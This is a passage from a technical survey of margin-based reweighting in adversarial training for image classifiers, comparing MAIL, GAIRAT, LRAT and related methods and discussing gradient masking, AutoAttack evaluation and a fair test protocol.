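| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.450 | 0.82 |
| −0.4 | 0.269 | 0.88 | 0.690 | 1.25 |
| −0.8 | 0.953 | 3.11 | 0.832 | 1.51 |

MAIL-AT gives 99.8% of the total weight to the two images that the attack already defeats, so the network trains almost entirely on such examples. This doesn't fit the usual description of reweighting as a focus on images near the decision boundary. The attacked image with a margin of −0.8 gets about 385 times as much weight as the one at 0.1, which is closest to a tie. MAIL-TRADES gives the defeated images 69% of the weight, compared with 50% under equal weights.

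Concentrating the weight also makes the updates noisier. A standard formula for the effective number of examples divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For this batch of four images, it gives 1.5 under MAIL-AT and 3.4 under MAIL-TRADES.

An image's weight also depends heavily on the rest of the batch. If the other three margins were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the image at 0.1 would have a weight of 3.45 under MAIL-AT instead of 0.01. The swings are smaller in real training because batches of 128 vary much less in their make-up than batches of four.

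Whether to train mainly on images misclassified under attack depends on why those images are hard. Wang and colleagues warn that mislabelled images would get too much weight. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves for a simple linear classifier that adding hard examples to adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal examples.

### Burn-in

MAIL sets every weight to one for the first 74 epochs. The weights take effect at epoch 75, when the learning rate first drops to a tenth of its initial value. GAIRAT has a similar burn-in period of 30 to 100 epochs, depending on the experiment. Both papers delay the weighting because an untrained network's decision boundary is nearly meaningless, so distances to it are too. Wang and colleagues add that early mistakes in the weights could build up as training continues.

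This is sensible, but the experiments with GAIRAT don't support it very well. If early weights were misleading, a short burn-in should lower robustness. Instead, shorter burn-ins gave higher accuracy under PGD and slightly lower accuracy on clean images, just as lower values of c did. The length of the burn-in seems to be mostly another way to control the total amount of reweighting, at least when robustness is measured with PGD.

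The timing also makes MAIL's results harder to explain. Most of the training is ordinary adversarial training, and the weights only affect the later phase, when learning rates are small and robust overfitting tends to set in. A gain from the weights could come from better use of hard images or from less overfitting, and comparing final accuracies can't separate the two.

### Which term to weight

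GAIRAT's version for TRADES, called GAIR-TRADES, weights only the clean image's cross-entropy, while MAIL's version, MAIL-TRADES, weights only the KL term. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* justifies weighting the cross-entropy on the grounds that TRADES generates its attacked images without using the label, so the training signal for them depends heavily on the clean images.

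The choice matters most for images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Their attacked PMs are usually negative, so MAIL-TRADES gives them large weights. But those weights apply only to the KL term, which doesn't use the label and so doesn't correct a network that classifies a clean image of a cat as a dog. Only the cross-entropy term moves the prediction toward "cat", and MAIL-TRADES doesn't increase that term for these images. It does keep every image at full weight in the cross-entropy, so safe images still contribute to training, whereas MAIL-AT gives them almost no weight.

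In an experiment with MART, replacing the factor 1 − p_y in the KL term with GAIRAT's weight had little effect. This suggests that weights help more elsewhere in the loss than in the KL term. However, the experiment used weights based on step counts and tested robustness with PGD, and MART's factor already gave more weight to badly classified images.

GAIR-RST, a variant for training with additional unlabelled images, attacks each image with both PGD and CW and weights the corresponding KL terms by w and 1 − w, respectively. If PGD quickly causes an image to be misclassified, the image counts mainly through its PGD version; otherwise, it counts mainly through its CW version. No image loses influence overall, which avoids the main risk of GAIRAT's steep curve. GAIR-RST's accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.64%, compared with 59.53% without the weights.

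### Other formulas for the weight

Zeng and colleagues had proposed a margin-based weight in 2020, a year before MAIL:

$$s = e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}}$$

Zeng and colleagues compute their weights from the attacked PM, and α controls the strength of the weighting. For the many images whose margins are well above the bias, MAIL-AT's weights are roughly proportional to Zeng and colleagues' weights with α = 10, because the sigmoid is nearly an exponential there and rescaling removes the constant factor that the bias contributes. The two rules differ at low margins, where the sigmoid flattens but the exponential keeps growing as the margin falls.

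The largest α that Zeng and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is 2, so their weighting is much gentler, with a multiplier that ranges from 0.14 to 7.4. They also don't rescale the weights during training, so a batch with many successfully attacked images produces a larger overall loss, which has an effect similar to raising the learning rate.

They expect attackers to favour vulnerable images, so they interpret the weight as the ratio between how often an image occurs under attack and how often it occurs in the data. Minimising the weighted loss then prepares the network for that attacker. This justification doesn't rely on capacity. On CIFAR-10, the weighted version of TRADES gained 0.7 points against an ordinary attack and 3.8 points against an attacker who samples images by these weights. The larger gain is on the measure closer to the training objective, and a real attacker might choose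 images differently.

Zeng and colleagues also include the weight in the loss that PGD maximises. With two classes this doesn't change the attack, because the weight and the loss both rise as p_y falls. Their gradients therefore point the same way, and PGD uses only the gradient's signs. With more classes, the weight also pushes the attack toward the strongest rival class. When Holtz and colleagues added their own learned weight to an attack in this way, the attack became slightly weaker, and the network's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.3%.

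All these rules give the largest weight to the lowest margin. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) uses a formula that peaks at the decision boundary instead:

$$w = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{margin}| + \epsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation bound. Because of the absolute value, an image far on the wrong side of the boundary counts as little as one equally far on the correct side. The method uses these numbers as sampling probabilities to choose which images to attack. It doesn't multiply the loss by them, though the formula could serve as a weight. The table applies several rules to the four margins of the worked batch and rescales the results to average one. It ignores the small constant in the last formula.

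| Rule | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-AT | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 3.11 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| Zeng and colleagues, α = 2 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 2.39 |
| Zeng and colleagues, α = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Inverse of the absolute margin | 0.43 | 2.59 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The inverse rule follows the idea of concentrating on images near the decision boundary, and its weights differ from MAIL-AT's for almost every image. Comparing the two as loss weights would show whether images the model misclassifies under attack or images near the boundary are more useful for training.

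Wang and colleagues compared three weighting functions, using TRADES on CIFAR-10. One was a step function that gives images with margins above the bias a raw weight of 0.2 and all others 0.8. It reached 50.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.60% for the sigmoid. Standard deviations were about 0.2 points over five runs, so the sigmoid's smooth shape added little beyond sorting images into two groups.

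A hinge function did much worse, at 43.40%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the zero weights it gives to all images below the bias. But the formula they print, max(0, γ(PM − β)), grows with the margin, so it would give zero weight to the most vulnerable images and the largest weights to the safest. If they ran it as printed, the result would be evidence that favouring safe images does harm, and so some support for the direction of MAIL's weights, but we could learn little from it about hinge shapes.

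A more recent approach sets weights by class instead of by image. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) raises the weights of hard classes and lowers those of easy ones as training proceeds, with separate weights for clean and attacked images. This averages out errors in individual margins, but gives easy and hard images of a cat the same weight. The paper combines these weights with its main method, which adjusts how soft the training labels are for each class. In its comparison, methods that change the labels had a smaller gap between training and test error than methods that reweight. Reweighting may therefore be a relatively weak remedy for overfitting, even if it improves on equal weights.

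### Learning the weights

MAIL and GAIRAT both assume that lower margins should mean larger weights. Holtz and colleagues let a small second network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, learn the relation from the margins over all classes. Their method, BiLAW, trains this network to choose weights that lower the loss on attacked validation images, which the classifier doesn't train on. Each round has three parts:

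1. Take a trial step with the classifier, using the current weights.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on a batch of attacked validation images, and adjust the weighting network to reduce it.
3. Return to the classifier as it was before the trial, and take the real step with the new weights.

The second part requires the effect of each weight on the validation loss. Let g_j be the gradient of training image j's loss with respect to the classifier's parameters, g_val the average gradient over the validation images, and η the learning rate. The trial step moves the parameters by −η times the weighted sum of the g_j. To first order, the validation loss therefore changes with image j's weight at the rate

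$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{val}}}{\partial w_j} = -\eta\; g_{\mathrm{val}} \cdot g_j$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a larger weight on image j lowers the validation loss, so the weighting network learns to raise that weight, and it learns to lower the weight if they point in opposite directions. An image with a wrong label would tend to have a gradient that conflicts with those of the validation images, so BiLAW could in principle learn to give it a smaller weight. But the weighting network takes only margins as input, so it gives a mislabelled image the same weight as a hard but correctly labelled one with the same margins.

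Holtz and colleagues also tried setting each weight directly in proportion to this gradient product, without a weighting network. With a large classifier on CIFAR-10, that version reached 42.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for unweighted adversarial training and 51.4% for BiLAW. Gradient products from single batches are noisy, and a weighting network smooths out the noise because it has to give similar weights to similar margins.

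The learned weights give some independent support to the assumption behind MAIL. BiLAW does not have to favour vulnerable images, yet it gave large weights more often to images from the more vulnerable animal classes than to images of ships and cars. People could hardly identify some of the test images with the highest weights. BiLAW needs extra computation because each update includes a trial step and an attack on a second batch of images. It also sets aside 2,000 training images, half to train the weighting network and half to decide when to stop training.

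### Weighted trainers written by language models

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can invent machine-learning methods. One of its 140 tasks is to write a new adversarial training procedure, which the benchmark then tests on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The models could read the code of existing methods, including TRADES and MART, but couldn't search the web.

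GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, wrote a trainer with margins in several places. Its attack maximises cross-entropy plus a penalty that grows as the logit margin shrinks. The training loss has an unweighted term for the clean image and two weighted terms for the attacked one, a cross-entropy with softened labels and another margin penalty. Lyu and colleagues give the weight as

$$w = 0.35 + 0.65\,\max\left(1 - p_y,\ \sigma(-m)\right)$$

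where p_y and the logit margin m both come from the clean image. The smallest possible weight is 0.35 and the largest is 1, so this is even gentler than MAIL-TRADES, and no image drops out of training.

The experts who assessed the submissions called this the most distinctive of the five models' methods and noted that only GPT-5.4 had considered the logit margin explicitly. In the weight, however, the margin has no effect. The true class's probability is

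$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j - z_y}} \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}} = \sigma(m)$$

because the sum includes the strongest rival's term, e⁻ᵐ, and every other term is positive. So 1 − p_y is never smaller than σ(−m), and the maximum always picks 1 − p_y. For logits of 4, 2 and 2, for example, 1 − p_y is 0.21 and σ(−m) is 0.12. The weight simplifies to 1 − 0.65p_y, which is MART's factor with a lower limit. The margin still affects the attack and the penalty term.

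The trainer from Qwen 3.6 Plus, an Alibaba model, weighted both the cross-entropy and the KL term by 1 − p_y on the attacked image. Of the five models' trainers, it did best on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and worst on MNIST. It differs from GPT-5.4's trainer in its attack and loss terms as well as its weights, so its better CIFAR results can't be credited to the weights alone.

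Lyu and colleagues scale their scores so that the worst existing method gets 0 on each measure and the best usually gets 50. Across the eight tasks on trustworthy learning, which include this one, GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4, the highest of the five models, while the best existing methods averaged 45.6. Seven of those tasks don't involve this trainer, so the average only roughly indicates how well it works.

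## Evaluating a model trained with margin weights

Margin weights can make a network look more robust under one attack and less robust under another. Wang and colleagues tested their networks at a bound of 8/255 with four attacks: PGD with 100 steps, APGD (PGD on cross-entropy with an adaptive step size), CW and AutoAttack. The table gives their averages over five training runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where AT means ordinary adversarial training.

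| Training method | No attack | PGD | APGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 53.20 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 50.95 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.37 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.92 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

MAIL-AT scores 6.3 points higher than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but 0.7 points lower under AutoAttack. GAIRAT, which bases its weights on step counts, gains 5.9 points under PGD and loses 11.6 under AutoAttack. Every attack gives an upper bound on robustness, so the lowest figure in each row is the most informative. By that measure, MAIL-AT adds no robustness and GAIRAT reduces it considerably.

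MAIL-TRADES does better. It gains only 1.0 point over TRADES under PGD but 2.5 under AutoAttack, far more than the variation between runs.

A large drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is a warning sign of gradient masking. The drop is 4.0 points for AT, 4.6 for TRADES and 3.1 for MAIL-TRADES, but 11.0 for MAIL-AT and 21.5 for GAIRAT. CW is a weaker attack than PGD on the AT network, but a stronger one on MAIL-AT and GAIRAT. Wang and colleagues suspect gradient masking in GAIRAT and recommend MAIL-TRADES as the default version of their own method. They don't say they suspect the same problem in MAIL-AT, though its drop is nearly three times that of AT.

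MAIL-TRADES's gain comes with a loss of 2.2 points of accuracy on clean images. Raising the multiplier λ on the KL term in TRADES can produce a similar tradeoff without any weights, and the weights may partly act as an unintended increase in λ. They average one, but they tend to be largest where the KL term is large, which raises the term's total. If two images have KL terms of 0.1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.6 and 1.4, the weighted average is 0.38 instead of 0.30, equivalent to a 27% increase in λ. Comparison with a TRADES network tuned to the same clean accuracy would show how much of the gain remains, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

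### Larger networks and other datasets

On WRN-32-10, a much larger network, the advantage of MAIL-TRADES nearly disappears:

| Training method | No attack | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 87.80 | 49.43 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.83 | 58.86 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
| GAIRAT | 86.30 | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 |
| TRADES | 86.36 | 54.88 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.00 | 57.40 | 56.20 | 53.90 |

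The gain over TRADES under AutoAttack is half a point. With standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.22 over five runs, the standard error of that difference is about 0.2, so the gain is probably real, but accuracy on clean images falls by 2.4 points. MAIL-AT gains 9.4 points under PGD and loses 1.4 under AutoAttack, a wider gap between the two attacks than on the small network.

Wang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, MAIL-AT was more accurate than AT under PGD (65.54% against 54.76%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (41.12% against 46.58%). MAIL-TRADES improved on TRADES under AutoAttack (49.10% against 45.74%) but was 4 points less accurate on clean images. There was no gain on CIFAR-100, where AT, TRADES and MAIL-TRADES all scored between 24.7% and 25.0% under AutoAttack and MAIL-AT scored 22.44%.

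### Step counts against margins

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of weight by adding each to the same three losses. The table shows their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, with margin weights computed from the attacked PM. The unweighted figures come from their main comparison.

| Loss | PGD, step count | PGD, margin | AutoAttack, unweighted | AutoAttack, step count | AutoAttack, margin |
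|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 54.14 | 55.25 | 44.90 | 36.32 | 44.10 |
| MART | 53.16 | 53.65 | 48.40 | 46.00 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 51.67 | 53.67 | 48.10 | 44.40 | 50.60 |

MAIL, which weights examples by margin, was more accurate under AutoAttack than GAIRAT, which weights them by step count, in all three comparisons, by 7.8, 1.2 and 6.2 points. This is decent evidence that MAIL is better than GAIRAT, but weaker evidence that margins are better than step counts, because the two methods also use different functions to turn the measurement into a weight. With TRADES, they also weight different terms of the loss.

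Compared with unweighted training, step-count weights lowered AutoAttack accuracy with all three losses. Margin weights raised it with TRADES but lowered it with the other two. MART lost 1.2 points with margin weights, which is easy to miss because Wang and colleagues leave MAIL-MART out of their main comparison.

Small differences across the two sets of results deserve some caution, though, because GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.32% in one and 33.35% in the other. The standard deviations are below 0.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the paper gives no other explanation.

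### Multiplying the logits by ten

Evidence that PGD overrates GAIRAT came early. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT's WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 alone and attacked it with a slightly altered PGD. Their attack multiplies the logits by a positive number α before computing the loss:

$$L_{\alpha} = -\log\frac{e^{\alpha z_y}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

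Ordinary PGD has α = 1. Scaling the logits leaves the decision boundary where it was, so only the search for adversarial examples changes.

The evaluation used 20 steps of PGD and also PGD+, which takes 40 steps from each of five random starts. It compared the model trained with margin weights with two others, one from ordinary adversarial training and one from friendly adversarial training (FAT), which trains on milder adversarial images.

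| Training method | PGD, α = 1 | PGD, α = 10 | PGD+, α = 1 | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

The figures for α = 1 come from the methods' original papers, so each row mixes two evaluations. But Hitaj and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied α from 0.01 to 100 themselves. AT and FAT were weakest at α = 1, and GAIRAT at α = 10.

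For AT and FAT, scaling only weakens the attack. For GAIRAT, it finds adversarial examples for roughly another tenth of the test images. These examples were already within the bound, but ordinary PGD missed them because the gradient it followed did not lead to them, a problem known as gradient masking. When each model is attacked at the scale that lowers its accuracy most, GAIRAT goes from 7 points ahead of AT to nearly 3 points behind.

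The search improves because scaling the logits changes the direction of the gradient. The gradient of cross-entropy weights each rival class's logit by that class's probability. Scaling changes these probabilities, and therefore how strongly the attack tries to raise each rival's logit.

In a problem with ten classes, an example might have a logit of 0.4 for the true class, 0.3 for the strongest rival and 0 for the other eight. The strongest rival then has 14% of the rivals' total probability at α = 1 and 72% at α = 10. At α = 1, PGD therefore mostly pushes the example toward classes that are unlikely to become the prediction.

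When the outputs are this flat, PGD can also raise the loss without bringing the image any closer to being misclassified. For example, an image whose true class has probability 0.20, with the rest spread evenly over nine rivals, is classified correctly but has a loss of 1.61. If the true class instead has probability 0.35 and one rival has 0.36, the image is misclassified, but the loss is only 1.05. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore ranks the first image above the second.

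Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling the logits restores the flow of gradients to the image. The Atzmon model in the AutoAttack comparison needed smaller logits because its outputs were too confident for cross-entropy to work. GAIRAT needs larger ones, which suggests that its outputs are too flat. GAIRAT's weights could well be the cause, because once an image survives all ten steps of PGD, that image's weight falls almost to zero and training does little to widen its margin further. Nobody in this exchange tested that explanation.

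The GAIRAT paper had suggested testing with 200 small steps of PGD, but this common check would not have caught the problem. The extra steps barely lowered the accuracy, which researchers usually take as a sign that the attack has reached its full strength. PGD had converged, but on images that the network still classified correctly.

Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, but expected GAIRAT to be vulnerable to it. Wang and colleagues later confirmed this on the same architecture, measuring 40.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points lower than under the scaled attack.

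### Weights fitted to one attack

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. They argue that an image is safe or vulnerable only relative to a particular attack, so weights computed with PGD can be wrong for CW. They found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. They also found that the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD differed substantially from the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW. GAIRAT would give almost no weight to an image that resists PGD, even if it is highly vulnerable to CW.

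Part of the mismatch may come from the use of two different measures of vulnerability: the true class's probability on the attacked image for PGD, and the attacked PM for CW. These measures can rank images differently. Suppose one image has a true-class probability of 0.45 with every other class near 0.06, and another has a true-class probability of 0.50 with one other class at 0.49. The first image is more vulnerable according to the true class's probability but much safer according to PM.

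If the trouble were only a mismatch of attacks, then training with CW should protect against CW. Gao and colleagues tried this with GAIRAT, and accuracy under CW fell just as it had before. They conclude that the step count suits only PGD. But Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with margins, swapping the attack that generates the training images:

| Method | Training attack | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
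|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-AT | PGD | 84.52 | 55.25 | 44.22 |
| MAIL-AT | CW | 81.84 | 65.55 | 37.20 |
| MAIL-AT | KL | 85.33 | 51.34 | 32.10 |
| MAIL-TRADES | PGD | 80.83 | 54.84 | 49.90 |
| MAIL-TRADES | CW | 80.33 | 57.55 | 50.20 |
| MAIL-TRADES | KL | 81.84 | 53.68 | 50.60 |

MAIL-AT scored highest under PGD when it had trained on CW images, so fitting the weights to PGD can't be the reason for that score. The 28-point drop to AutoAttack looks much more like gradient masking. Choosing among these six networks by PGD accuracy would mean picking one of the two worst. MAIL-TRADES is far steadier, with AutoAttack accuracy that varies by only 0.7 points.

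The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose is locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT). It attacks each image with both PGD and CW, and weights each attacked version by how badly the network does on it:

$$\Big[C - \sum_j \omega_j\Big]_+ L(x, y) + \sum_j \omega_j\,L(x'_j, y), \qquad \omega_j = 2\sqrt{1 - V_j}$$

The sum runs over the attacks, x′ⱼ is the image that attack j produces, and V is the measure of vulnerability for that attack, with low values for vulnerable images. The term in square brackets, which counts as zero when it is negative, keeps every image in training. If an image's attacked versions have a total weight below C, which is set to 0.1, the clean image makes up the difference.

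The weights vary much less between images than GAIRAT's. An image with V = 0.91 under PGD and 0.84 under CW has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and one with V = 0.19 and −0.44 has weights of 1.8 and 2.4. The more vulnerable image's weights add up to three times the other's. Under GAIRAT, with the shift c in its formula set to −1, the ratio between two images' weights can reach about 163,000.

On a ResNet-18, the method gained against the two attacks it had trained on and hardly at all against anything else:

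| Method | No attack | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |

LRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly below AT's on WRN-32-10 and on SVHN. A version for TRADES gained at most 0.1 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is minor and attribute its small size to yet other images being vulnerable to AutoAttack.

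LRAT avoids GAIRAT's collapse, and its ablation suggests that the floor helps. With both attacks but no floor, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.80%, below plain adversarial training. It was 48.60% with the floor, and 48.90% with a floor that used the PGD image instead of the clean one. Any effect from the floor is a little puzzling, because under the printed formula it applies only to images whose V stays above about 0.99 under both attacks.

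The standard deviations in these results, between 0.1 and 0.3 points, come from repeating the attacks five times with different random starts. Gao and colleagues don't report repeating the training, which usually causes more variation, so the results probably vary more than these standard deviations show.

### Reruns by other researchers

In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) retrained several weighted methods on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10. They kept each method's own settings but used the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay throughout, and averaged three runs. They had a stake in the results because they were comparing these methods with one of their own, but they had no obvious reason to favour plain adversarial training over MAIL.

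| Method | No attack | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.21 | 56.12 | 54.95 | 51.92 | 61.05 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 85.13 | 56.63 | 53.97 | 50.01 | 60.75 |
| MAIL | 86.81 | 60.49 | 51.45 | 47.11 | 59.25 |
| GAIRAT | 85.41 | 60.76 | 45.02 | 42.29 | 52.32 |

All three weighted methods score higher than AT under PGD but lower under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, the gentle exponential weights of Zeng and colleagues score 1.9 points below AT, MAIL scores 4.8 below and GAIRAT 9.6 below. This order is consistent with stronger weighting doing more damage, though the methods also differ in other ways.

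SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. PGD uses the real gradient, so it should be the stronger attack, and on the AT network it is, by almost 5 points. But SPSA is stronger by 1.2 points on MAIL and by 8.4 on GAIRAT. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal among the signs of gradient masking. Black-box attacks are relatively easy to defend against, which is why Wang and colleagues chose not to focus on them, but this also makes SPSA's advantage on MAIL and GAIRAT more revealing.

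Fakorede and colleagues don't specify which version of MAIL they ran. Their result under AutoAttack almost matches the 47.10% that Wang and colleagues report for MAIL-AT on a similar network, so they probably ran MAIL-AT. If so, their result confirms the weakness of MAIL-AT but doesn't test the gain of MAIL-TRADES.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023), also found that GAIRAT and MAIL improved robustness to PGD and a one-step attack but reduced it against CW, AutoAttack and a minimum-norm attack. The paper's own weights include an added constant, which keeps easy images contributing to training, much as LRAT's floor is meant to.

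The choice of loss also seems to matter. *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists a ResNet-18 version of MAIL with a mean-squared-error loss at 51.88% under PGD and 48.90% under AutoAttack. This is 3.4 points lower than MAIL-AT under PGD and 4.7 points higher under AutoAttack. Showing that the weights contributed to these results would require a comparison with an unweighted network trained with the same loss.

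### Where the methods stand on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks GAIRAT 35th for CIFAR-10, with 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above the other results of between 32% and 42%. The listed model is GAIR-RST, the version trained with additional unlabelled images. Its unweighted counterpart ranks just below it at 59.53%, so reweighting accounts for very little of the high score.

MAIL isn't on the RobustBench leaderboard. Its best CIFAR-10 average, 53.90% for MAIL-TRADES on WRN-32-10, would place it around 62nd. The top model scores 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images, using a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. The best score among models trained without extra or synthetic images is 58.09%. On CIFAR-100, the top model scores 42.67%, and MAIL-TRADES scores 24.80% on a ResNet-18.

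These comparisons mix differences in data, network size and method, so they don't rule out that margin weights would help a leading model. But the half-point that MAIL-TRADES gains on a large network is small compared with the gains from more data and larger networks.

### A faster strong attack

AutoAttack takes a long time to run, which is one reason that researchers fall back on PGD. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, put its cost at 65 times that of 20-step PGD on a ResNet-18. Their minimum-margin attack needs about 3% of AutoAttack's time, or roughly twice that of PGD. For one image, the fast version works as follows:

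1. Rank the wrong classes by their probability on the clean image, and keep the top three.
2. Run 20 steps of PGD to raise the logit of the highest-ranked class t above that of the true class, using z_t − z_y as the objective and halving the step size when progress stalls.
3. Stop if the network now misclassifies the image. Otherwise go on to the next class.

On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy was 51.14% under PGD, 46.69% under this attack and 46.43% under AutoAttack. A slower version of the attack, with 100 steps and all nine rival classes, lowered accuracy to 46.12%. Later researchers have used the attack where AutoAttack would take too long, as in the adaptive tests of *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024).

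The objective z_t − z_y suits networks trained with margin weights because their logits can have an unusual scale. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies the gradient of the objective by ten but does not change its signs, so PGD takes the same steps. Fixing the target class also prevents the attack from pushing toward many rival classes at once.

AutoAttack divides one logit difference by another so that its loss doesn't depend on scale, but this makes the attack less effective. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, 20 steps of PGD broke 5,219 of 10,000 test images with the plain logit difference, 5,078 with the ratio, and 5,172 with the difference between probabilities, which is PM's own formula for a fixed rival. Each alternative also broke a few images that the plain difference missed, so running several may still be worthwhile.

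### A test protocol

The tests below are for worst-case robustness. Some methods have another aim. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, gives less weight to extreme outliers and accepts slightly lower accuracy than unweighted training under PGD and CW, in exchange for better probabilistic robustness, which concerns how often perturbations cause errors instead of whether any can. For a method that claims to resist the strongest attack within a bound, a fair test has these parts:

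1. **An unweighted baseline with the same schedule.** Published AutoAttack results for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 vary enormously, even on similar wide networks. RobustBench lists 44.04% for the Mądry model, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reproduced 46.26%, Wang and colleagues got 48.46%, and Fakorede and colleagues got 51.92%. That range of almost 8 points is larger than any gain from MAIL under AutoAttack, so a baseline copied from another paper is worth little. MAIL makes a good baseline easy, because its weights are all one for the first 74 epochs. A researcher can save the network at that point and finish the training twice, with and without weights.

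2. **A checkpoint chosen with a strong attack.** Robust overfitting makes the choice of epoch important, and choosing it by PGD accuracy favours networks that mask their gradients. The minimum-margin attack is fast enough to run on held-out images after every epoch.

3. **AutoAttack on the whole test set**, for the weighted network and the baseline alike. PGD is worth reporting beside it, since a much larger drop from PGD to AutoAttack in the weighted network is a warning in itself.

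4. **A scale-free loss.** PGD on the logit difference, aimed at several rivals in turn, is the simplest choice. Repeating ordinary PGD with logits multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100 shows whether cross-entropy was misleading. The attack should be about as strong at a factor of 1 as at any other.

5. **Several training runs.** In the results of Wang and colleagues, AutoAttack accuracy typically has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points between runs. At 0.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of almost 0.6, so a one-point gain could easily be luck. With five runs of each method the standard error falls to about 0.25.

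6. **A comparison at equal clean accuracy.** For MAIL-TRADES this means training TRADES with several values of λ and comparing it at the point where both methods do equally well on clean images.

7. **An attack adapted to the defence**, if AutoAttack's result looks doubtful. Of the RobustBench entries, a model based on differential equations fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when its evaluators added adversarial images made for a related network. The Xiao model fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under one restart of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

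## When extra weight on hard examples does harm

Margin weighting is based on the assumption that a network becomes more robust when training gives more weight to the images it misclassifies under attack. But several studies have found that networks became more robust when they trained less on the hardest of those images, or not at all.

### Robust overfitting

Much of this work began as an attempt to explain robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large network whose accuracy under PGD was 99% on CIFAR-100's training images and 24% on its test images. Such a network doesn't obviously lack capacity, since it fits nearly every attacked training image. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and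 colleagues, 2022) reports that the usual remedies for overfitting do no better than stopping training early.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to the easy images, which PGD can no longer make the network misclassify, whereas Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the hard ones in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked CIFAR-10's training images by average loss under attack over a whole training run. A network trained on all of the images fitted the easy ones first. Late in training, the loss on the hard images fell fastest while robust test error rose.

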